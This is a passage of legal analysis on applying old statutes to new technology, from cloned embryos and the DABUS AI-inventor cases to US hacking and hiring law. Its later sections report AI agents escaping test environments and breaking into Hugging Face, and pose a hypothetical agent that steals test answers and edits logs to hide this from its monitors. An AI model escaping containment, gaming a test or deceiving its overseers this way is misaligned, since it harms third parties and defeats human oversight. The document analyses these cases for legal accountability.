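Lord Bingham then applied Lord Wilberforce's dissent, as Howells (2010) describes in *Quintavalle and the purposive approach*. He reasoned that a cloned embryo belonged to the same genus as a fertilised one and did not differ from it in kind. It was harder to say whether the Act was permissive or restrictive, because Parliament had allowed some research and banned some. But Parliament had plainly not meant to leave any of this work uncontrolled.

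Quintavalle also argued that if the Act covered cloning, it banned it. Section 3(3)(d) prohibited a licence for replacing the nucleus of a cell "of an embryo". Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that Parliament designed this ban to outlaw human cloning, but scientists later developed a technique that uses eggs. The Lords read the Act's general scope by its purpose, but they read this specific prohibition by its words and did not extend it to eggs. Eight months later, the Court of Justice treated "processing" and "transfer" in much the same way in *Lindqvist*.

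The ruling's factual weakness is Lord Bingham's assumption that Parliament in 1990 did not know an embryo could exist without fertilisation. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* calls this "complete rubbish", because some forms of mammalian cloning were well known by then and the Warnock Report of 1984 had mentioned nuclear replacement. If so, the reference to fertilisation looks more deliberate. It would still have been an odd choice, since nobody has suggested why Parliament would require a licence for research on fertilised embryos but not on cloned ones. In 2008 Parliament amended the definition of an embryo so that it no longer depended on fertilisation.

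### A machine named as inventor

Stephen Thaler built an AI system called DABUS, short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". It consists of many neural networks that link concepts into new combinations. In 2018 Thaler applied for British patents on a food container and an emergency light beacon, and in 2019 he filed an international application that later reached the Australian patent office. He stated that DABUS was the inventor and that he was not. He claimed the patents as the machine's owner.

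These were test cases in a campaign to have patent offices around the world accept AI inventors. The British and Australian offices did not dispute Thaler's account of how the inventions came about, so neither country's courts examined whether DABUS had worked alone.

An Australian regulation requires an applicant to "provide the name of the inventor". The Patents Act 1990 does not define that word, but section 15(1) lists the people who may receive a patent:

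- a person who is the inventor
- someone entitled to have the patent assigned to them
- someone who derives title from the inventor or from a person entitled to an assignment
- the legal representative of any of these who has died

Australia's Deputy Commissioner of Patents ruled in February 2021 that this list could not work if the inventor was a machine. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia overturned that decision five months later in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021).

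Justice Beach began by noting that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and that an agent can be a thing. "Computer", another agent noun, once meant a person who did calculations. "We are both created and create," the judge wrote. "Why cannot our own creations also create?" Courts had also let the concept of patentable subject matter, "manner of manufacture", expand as science advanced. Both that term and "inventor" come from the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624, so the judge saw little sense in reading one flexibly and the other rigidly.

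The judge then turned to section 2A, a purpose clause that Parliament had recently added to the Act. The clause provides that the patent system should promote "economic wellbeing through technological innovation and the transfer and dissemination of technology". The Deputy Commissioner had thought this relevant only if the other provisions were ambiguous. Justice Beach held that a court must always consider the clause.

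On this view, accepting AI inventors would encourage people to build inventive machines and use their output. Without patents, owners might keep the results secret, which would hinder the spread of technology. If a machine had done all the inventing, a rule that only humans can be inventors might leave nobody able to apply for a patent. Justice Beach called this "the antithesis of promoting innovation". A machine could not own a patent, but Thaler might claim one as DABUS's owner, much as the owner of an animal owns its young.

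### Why the purpose clause failed on appeal

The Commissioner of Patents appealed to the Full Court of the Federal Court. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), decided that April, Chief Justice Allsop, Justice Nicholas and three colleagues unanimously reversed the earlier decision. They quoted section 2A and summarised the arguments about it, but did not mention it in their own reasons. *Australia clarifies its position on AI inventorship* (2022), by Allens, which had represented Thaler, called this curious, pointing out that the section refers to innovation and the spread of technology but not to rewarding inventors.

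Under Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, judges must prefer the reading that best achieves a statute's purpose, and some American statutes contain similar instructions. The Full Court accepted that policy could inform its interpretation, but considered the text the surest guide to what Parliament meant.

The court read section 15(1) as tracing the right to a patent back to the inventor. The first item on the section's list is "a person who is the inventor", and everyone else on it must ultimately take their right from that person. DABUS has no legal identity, so it cannot assign anything. The history supported this reading, because the Patents Acts of 1903 and 1952 had also traced the right to an "actual inventor", and nothing in the documents behind the 1990 Act suggested a change.

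The Full Court also found more specific purposes than the one Justice Beach had used. The regulation requires an inventor's name so that the patent office can see why the applicant is entitled to a patent, and the rules on entitlement exist to reward human ingenuity. Both purposes concern the disputed provisions directly, whereas the purpose clause covers the whole patent system. The Court of Justice would probably also have chosen the more specific purposes.

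The judges were also wary of how Justice Beach had used purpose. They warned that a court should not decide which policy is desirable, attribute it to the legislation and then call it the legislation's purpose, which they said appeared to be his approach. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Parliament had written that patents should promote innovation. But Justice Beach added the claim that AI inventors would do so, relying partly on academic articles, and the Commissioner objected that there was no evidence for it. The clause also requires balancing the interests of producers, owners and users of technology and the public. A large increase in machine-generated patents could hurt users, but Justice Beach dismissed this concern in one paragraph.

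The explanatory memorandum weakened the purpose clause further. According to the Commissioner, it said the clause did not alter the Act's ordinary meaning or overturn established case law. The Full Court did not expressly rely on this statement, but its reading was consistent with it.

Finally, the Full Court doubted that there was a gap to fill. Justice Beach had feared that inventions by AI systems would be unpatentable unless the machine could be the inventor. The Full Court replied that who counts as an inventor is a question of law, and that a human who owned, maintained and ran the machine might qualify. Nobody had argued this point because the parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor. The apparent gap came largely from that agreement, unlike the gap in *SCHUFA*.

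The High Court of Australia refused Thaler leave to appeal in November 2022, according to vLex's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*. The Full Court had said that the policy questions needed attention "with some urgency", but that they were not for judges to settle in this case.

### The British judgment

The British Patents Act 1977 has no purpose clause, and it defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". Every British judge who heard Thaler's case held that DABUS was not an inventor. Lord Justice Birss dissented in the Court of Appeal on a different point. He held that the applications could proceed because Thaler had named what he honestly believed to be the deviser.

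Lord Kitchin gave the Supreme Court's unanimous judgment in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). He did not decide whether the law should recognise AI inventors, because that was a question of policy. He held that the Patents Act 1977 permitted "only one interpretation", under which an inventor must be a natural person. The Act lists those who may receive a patent and adds "and to no other person", so a court cannot extend the list to the owner of an inventive machine.

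Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin replied that this rule concerns physical property, and an idea for a container is not physical. He agreed with Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing in the Court of Appeal that Parliament did not have inventive machines in mind when it wrote the patent scheme, and that granting patents for their inventions would require amending it.

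Lord Kitchin did not mention the "always speaking" doctrine. Four of the five judges had decided *News Corp* on that doctrine eight days before they heard Thaler's appeal, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight. More likely, the judges concluded that the statute's text did not allow the updated reading that the doctrine would have required.

The ruling may matter less in practice than it appears. Lord Kitchin said the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Most companies that use AI in research can make that claim, though it becomes harder to make honestly as the human contribution shrinks to typing a request.

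### Things the law controls and people it gives rights to

The courts in Thaler's cases did not apply Lord Wilberforce's test, but they would probably have reached the same result if they had. The table shows how the test applies to both disputes.

| Lord Wilberforce's question | Cloned embryo | AI inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new thing belong to the same genus? | Yes, it is a live human embryo | Doubtful, because it produces inventions but is not a person |
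| Does a clear purpose require the extension? | Yes, to keep embryo research under control | Unclear, because a human may qualify as the inventor |
| Is the law restrictive? | Partly, but it was meant to leave nothing uncontrolled | Yes, it has a closed list of people who may receive a patent |
| Does the new thing differ in kind? | No | Yes, it cannot hold or transfer rights |

The main difference between the Acts is that an inventor can own a patent, assign it and waive the right to be named on it, whereas an embryo does nothing under the 1990 Act. The duties in the 1990 Act fall on researchers and clinics, and including cloned embryos only meant that they needed a licence for one more kind of embryo.

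Justice Beach tried to avoid this problem by recognising DABUS as the inventor but leaving all the rights to humans. But a court would then have to choose which human gets the rights. The Full Court listed as candidates the owner of the computer, the developer of the software, the owner of the code's copyright and the person who supplied the data. It also asked whether the test for an inventive step should become stricter once machines can invent. The Patents Act has no answers to these questions, so a judge who answered them would be filling the kind of gap that Lord Wilberforce described.

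Waiting for Parliament also had different consequences in the two cases. If the Lords had refused to extend the 1990 Act, scientists could have worked on cloned embryos without supervision until new legislation passed. Refusing Thaler's patents left the public free to use his food container, which the patents would have restricted for up to 20 years.

Treating an agent as an "AI system" under the AI Act is like the Lords' decision on cloned embryos, while treating it as a deployer would be like naming DABUS as an inventor.

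### Newspapers without paper and programs for any computer

In *News Corp*, the Supreme Court refused to extend a tax relief for newspapers to their digital editions, although the two products served almost the same function. Britain charged no value added tax (VAT) on newspapers, and the publisher claimed the same treatment for digital editions of *The Times* and *The Sun* sold between 2010 and 2016. A tribunal found that the digital editions had essentially the same content as the printed papers. It also found that the relief's purpose was to promote literacy, knowledge and informed public debate, which a digital edition does equally well.

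Hamblen and Burrows thought this purpose was too broad to decide the case, because it also covers rolling news websites, which people don't call newspapers. In tax law, how far to extend a relief is a budgetary choice. They also considered a digital edition different in kind, because a newspaper in 1975 was a physical object that could be read without a device. A newspaper with colour photographs, or one printed on a substitute for paper, would still have qualified for the relief. Parliament expressly extended the relief to electronic newspapers from May 2020.

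The year 1975 mattered because EU law, which then applied in Britain, let countries keep their existing zero rates but not extend them. The judges therefore applied the "always speaking" doctrine in its narrowest form. Without that freeze, a court might have compared functions, as the Court of Justice did with e-books. Most statutes on AI have no such freeze, so the case is a weak guide to them.

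Lord Leggatt agreed with the result in *News Corp* but thought the "always speaking" doctrine was too general to be useful, because different kinds of change call for different treatment. A change in language, he thought, should not alter a statute. A law passed under Henry VII required a jury of "twelve sad men", and "sad" then meant sober. His view weakens Justice Beach's argument from the word "computer", because the meaning of "inventor" in an older Act would not change just because people began to call machines inventors.

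Lord Leggatt and Lord Briggs wrote the Supreme Court's next important judgment on applying old words to AI, *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The company wanted to patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend music or videos with a similar emotional effect. The European Patent Convention and the British Act exclude "programs for computers" from patents, but only "as such". The company argued that "computer" meant a conventional digital computer, so its neural network was not a program for a computer.

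The Court refused to limit the word to the technology common today, because that would leave out old analogue machines and quantum computers. It held that a program is a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to process data, and that a neural network is therefore a program whatever hardware it runs on. As with DABUS, an AI developer had asked for a reading that would help it obtain a patent, but this time the flexible reading counted against the developer because the disputed word was part of an exclusion from patentability.

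The company still won its appeal. The Court abandoned the approach that English courts had followed since 2006 and adopted the European Patent Office's, under which a claim that involves any physical hardware is not for a program "as such". The UK patent office must now decide which features contribute to the invention's technical character and whether the invention is new and inventive. The broad reading of "computer" therefore did the company little harm, because the Court had also made the exclusion very easy to avoid.

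## Hacking laws, hiring tools and state AI acts: the American courts

American judges once relied on a law's purpose at least as freely as the Court of Justice does now. A federal law of 1885 made it illegal to pay a foreigner's passage to the United States under a contract for "labor or service of any kind". A New York church did this for an English clergyman. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court accepted that the words covered him, but ruled for the church because Congress had been worried about cheap manual labour. Textualists now cite the case as a warning against letting purpose override the text.

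Their main argument is constitutional. A federal bill normally becomes law when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it. Members may vote for that text with different hopes, and its wording often reflects what opponents would accept. A judge who extends the law beyond its text to serve its purpose may therefore undo a compromise. This objection is weaker against European judges, because the EU legislature adopts a law's recitals together with its articles. Congress does not vote on the committee reports in which American lawyers often look for a statute's purpose.

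Under textualism, a law's words keep the meaning they had at enactment, but they can apply to things that didn't exist then. As Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world". A 1984 law on computers can therefore cover a telephone made in 2026. State courts have their own methods, and California's judges generally give purpose more weight than the Supreme Court does.

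### A result nobody expected in 1964

Gerald Bostock worked in child welfare for Clayton County, Georgia, and lost his job after joining a gay softball league. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire someone because of that person's sex. Hardly anyone in Congress in 1964 thought the law protected gay employees, and later Congresses considered bills to add sexual orientation but never enacted one.

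In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Title VII protects gay and transgender employees. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read "because of" in its usual legal sense, under which a fact is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome. If an employer dismisses a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, changing the employee's sex changes the outcome. The Court reached this result without giving the word "sex" a new meaning. Gorsuch wrote that "the limits of the drafters' imagination" were no reason to ignore what the law required.

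The dissenters were also textualists. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that Gorsuch had combined the literal meanings of separate words. He said ordinary readers in 1964 would have understood the phrase as a whole and would not have thought of sexual orientation. Textualism can therefore make outcomes as hard to predict as purposive reading does when judges disagree about what counts as a text's ordinary meaning.

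*Bostock* is useful to anyone who wants an old statute to cover AI. In *Lindqvist*, the drafters' ignorance of the web counted against treating web pages as a "transfer". Under Gorsuch's approach in *Bostock*, that ignorance would not have mattered, and the case would have depended on what the word ordinarily meant in 1995. But the approach works only if the new facts satisfy every element of the statute, and autonomous software makes one element of computer-crime laws hard to prove.

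### Narrowing the hacking law

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for an acquaintance who paid him and was secretly working with the FBI. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access". The Act defines this as using authorized access to a computer to obtain information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain".

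In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depended largely on the word "so". She read it as referring to the method of access just described, which meant that the crime is entering files or databases that are off limits to the user. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, although his motive was bad. The government's reading would also have made criminals of millions of employees who break office rules by reading the news on a work computer.

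Van Buren had also relied on the rule of lenity, which favours the defendant in case of doubt. Barrett did not need it, because the statute's text and structure already supported Van Buren. American judges usually apply lenity only when other methods of interpretation leave a real ambiguity.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied both the case and the rule to an AI agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that shops for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to comply.

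The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He cited a dictionary and a definition from the federal firearms chapter, although Congress's general definition of "whoever" is nearly the same. *Van Buren* describes access as entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so the customer was the one who entered.

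Smith then supported the result with lenity and the statute's purpose. Congress had wanted to stop people breaking into computers, and Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Smith thus used purpose to keep the statute narrow, as American courts often do in criminal law. The court limited its ruling to this record and left open whether a developer might control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining entry. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place in September.

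That reservation may cause trouble, because companies can't easily design products around an unclear limit. In a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its users, and to treat the provider as the legal actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line."

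### A limit on agencies

Federal agencies face a further obstacle, the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance, and that a merely plausible reading of an old statute is not enough. The Federal Trade Commission could probably still sue an AI company for deceiving its customers, since its statute has long served that purpose. The doctrine would very likely stop it from using the same statute to require licences for frontier models. The doctrine does not restrict private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who brought the main American cases on AI harms discussed here.

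### The hiring vendor as an employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

Workday answered that it only supplied software and was not his prospective employer. The federal laws on these three kinds of discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of one, but they don't define "agent". Here it means someone who acts for another, and the possible agent was Workday itself, not its software.

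Judge Rita Lin allowed that theory to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* in July 2024. Courts had already treated a business as an employer's agent when the employer delegated a traditional function to it, and rejecting applicants is such a function. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools went beyond applying the employers' criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not be an agent, because the employer still chooses among them.

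Lin also argued from purpose. She wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She gave the example of a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know this would have no intent to discriminate, so if agents could not be held liable, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

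This gap resembles the one in *SCHUFA*, where the credit agency produced the score and the bank refused the loan. Lin's reading is the easier of the two to defend, because Congress had already made agents liable and she had to decide only whether Workday was one. Mobley had also called Workday an "employment agency", but Lin dismissed that claim because the statutes use the term for businesses that find workers for employers or jobs for workers.

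A critic could object that "agent" traditionally implies someone under the employer's control, whereas Workday sells much the same product to thousands of companies. The objection has some merit, and evidence of how much the employers configured the tools will matter. The 2024 ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. The order did not decide whether the tools discriminate, which Workday denies. The company can ask Lin to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence. California reduced the uncertainty under its own law in October 2025, when its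 employment regulations began to state expressly that anyone who screens applicants for an employer, including with an automated system, is an agent.

### A break-in that no human chose

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST asked for injunctions and legal costs but no damages.

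The federal hacking law, the CFAA, was an unpromising basis for liability because it requires intentional access. Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) points out that such laws assume a human intended the break-in. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that lawyers generally think neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to have violated the CFAA, partly because no person decided to enter the other companies' systems. The escapes differ from the Morris worm of 1988, to which some people have compared them, because Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. The appeals court held that this was enough for a conviction, although he had not meant to do so much damage.

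LASST relied instead on section 502 of California's Penal Code, a 1987 law that applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the claim. The wording about causing access suits the case well. In the Perplexity case the Ninth Circuit found a user behind the agent, but OpenAI's tests had no customer. OpenAI had started the agents, set their task and supplied the computers, so if the agents count as tools, they were OpenAI's tools.

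"Knowingly" is harder to apply. Under the Penal Code, it means knowing the facts that make the conduct a crime, and does not require knowing that the conduct is illegal. The relevant fact is that agents were entering Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it learned this only days later, from Hugging Face.

LASST has two ways around this. One is to show that OpenAI knew enough beforehand. According to the complaint, agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as a failure to control agents that the company knew had gone rogue.

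If those facts are right, they show carelessness and perhaps recklessness. But a company can know that agents have misused an internal tool without knowing that they are inside another company's servers. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but normally only if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. LASST would need internal messages or similar evidence to prove both.

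The other way is to use what the agents wrote. One called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", and others described their conduct as out of scope and unethical. A company normally knows what its employees learn at work, so if the agents were employees, these passages would nearly settle the case. But a tool has no knowledge that a court can attribute to its owner. LASST can easily argue either that OpenAI acted through its tools or that the agents had guilty knowledge, but it is difficult to argue both. The Anthropic escapes would be harder still for a plaintiff, because in some of those tests the models had been told in their prompts that everything around them was simulated, which a configuration error made untrue.

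Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This prevents OpenAI from treating the agents as independent hackers. It doesn't establish the missing element of knowledge, because a plaintiff must prove every element of the offence before any defence matters. The defendant can also still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's own harm is the staff time it spent briefing officials and the public about the breach, while the computers belonged to Hugging Face.

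LASST brought the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the staff time it spent may be enough to let it sue. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can lose money or property by diverting staff to deal with an unlawful practice, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare a lawsuit.

A state judge in San Francisco has more room to read section 502 by its purpose than the Ninth Circuit had, and the Ninth Circuit's view of the section does not bind state courts. The legislature stated in section 502 that it wanted to "expand the degree of protection" against unauthorised access. Section 4 of the Penal Code requires judges to read the code by the fair meaning of its terms "with a view to effect its objects", and rejects the old rule that penal laws must be read strictly. California courts still apply lenity when two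 readings are equally convincing. These points would help a judge who read "causes to be accessed" broadly. They would not justify replacing "knowingly" with "recklessly", because the legislature chose the stricter word and people can be imprisoned under the same text.

OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. Reports from the autumn of 2026 mention no ruling. Even if LASST wins, it might achieve little, because the main injunction it wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" entering systems or causing its agents to do so. An escape that nobody at the company noticed would raise the same dispute.

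California's attorney general took a different route in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and unfair competition, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given what OpenAI knew about its models and its test environment. The state can therefore use evidence of carelessness that might not prove knowledge under section 502. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests, which depends on human statements rather than an agent's intent. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

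Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab faces. That is a weak legal defence, but other plaintiffs also seem to think the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Days earlier, four advocacy groups, with LASST's founder among their lawyers, had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

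California's definition of nuisance, which dates from 1872, covers anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. That could describe a great many business activities. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend the state's nuisance law to opioid marketing, partly because it saw no natural limit to such liability. A California judge could ask where liability for unsafe software would end.

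### Two ways to draft for the unexpected

Texas and California have each tried to write an AI statute that will still work when something unforeseen happens. Both took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas legislature instructed courts that its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act "shall be broadly construed and applied to promote its underlying purposes", which include advancing responsible AI and protecting people from known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A textualist has to respect this instruction because it is part of the text.

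California's SB 53 has no such instruction. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Two of the four kinds of incident it lists expressly concern a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

Suppose a large developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased frontier model at its California offices. An agent escapes the test environment, enters a Dallas parts dealer's server and copies a file that it thinks contains the answers to the test. It then edits the developer's activity log so that the monitoring team sees nothing unusual. An engineer discovers this a week later. Nobody is hurt, and the dealer spends $40,000 on repairs.

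| Provision | Condition | Does the escape meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas: encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | The developer intentionally aims to influence a person | No |
| Texas: unlawful discrimination | Intent to discriminate | No |
| California: access to a model's weights, or their removal | Death or bodily injury | No |
| California: loss of control | Death or bodily injury | No |
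| California: harm from a catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk has materialised | No |
| California: deception of the developer | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The Texas Act does not cover the escape, however broadly a judge reads it. Its prohibitions for private companies concern conduct such as manipulation, discrimination and sexual images of children, and depend on what the developer intended. The closest prohibition covers AI that encourages "a person" to commit a crime, but the agent encouraged nobody and committed the break-in itself. The Act does not require anyone to report accidents, and the attorney general cannot seek penalties for a system that nobody has deployed.

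A clause calling for broad construction can extend only the rules a statute already contains. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993) about the federal racketeering law, which Congress had told courts to read liberally. It held that the instruction guards against overly narrow readings but does not let courts apply the law to new purposes. In Texas the clause could help a court decide whether an unusual program is an "artificial intelligence system", or whether a company has deployed one. The statute's protective aim is broad enough to include the parts dealer in Dallas, but none of its prohibitions covers the dealer's case.

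SB 53 comes closer because its drafters described the event itself. Its definition of an incident includes a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which covers editing the log. The definition doesn't require injury or human intent, but the model must have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Conduct that can create such a risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control.

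The developer has two decent objections. The first is that a raid on a parts dealer shows nothing about disasters on that scale. Whether it does depends on expert evidence, though a model that can enter a company unnoticed and hide the intrusion from its own monitors might do the same at a hospital or a power company. The second is that SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and hackers ordinarily cover their tracks. But the test was designed to see whether the agent could fool its target, and the agent fooled the people running the test. This objection should therefore fail unless the developer was also testing whether the agent would fool them.

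If the agent had left the log alone, SB 53 would not require a report. The escape would still be a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but the law's loss-of-control item applies only when the loss causes death or bodily injury, and a judge could not remove those words to serve the aim of early warning. The European definition of a serious incident has the same weakness. California's item on deception covers near misses, which the EU legislature deleted from its own definition, but only those in which the model deceived its developer.

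SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so a Californian judge would not face the European problem of deciding whether the escaped model had reached a market. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer in the example had promised in its framework to isolate test environments and had not done so, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for that failure, even without a reportable incident.
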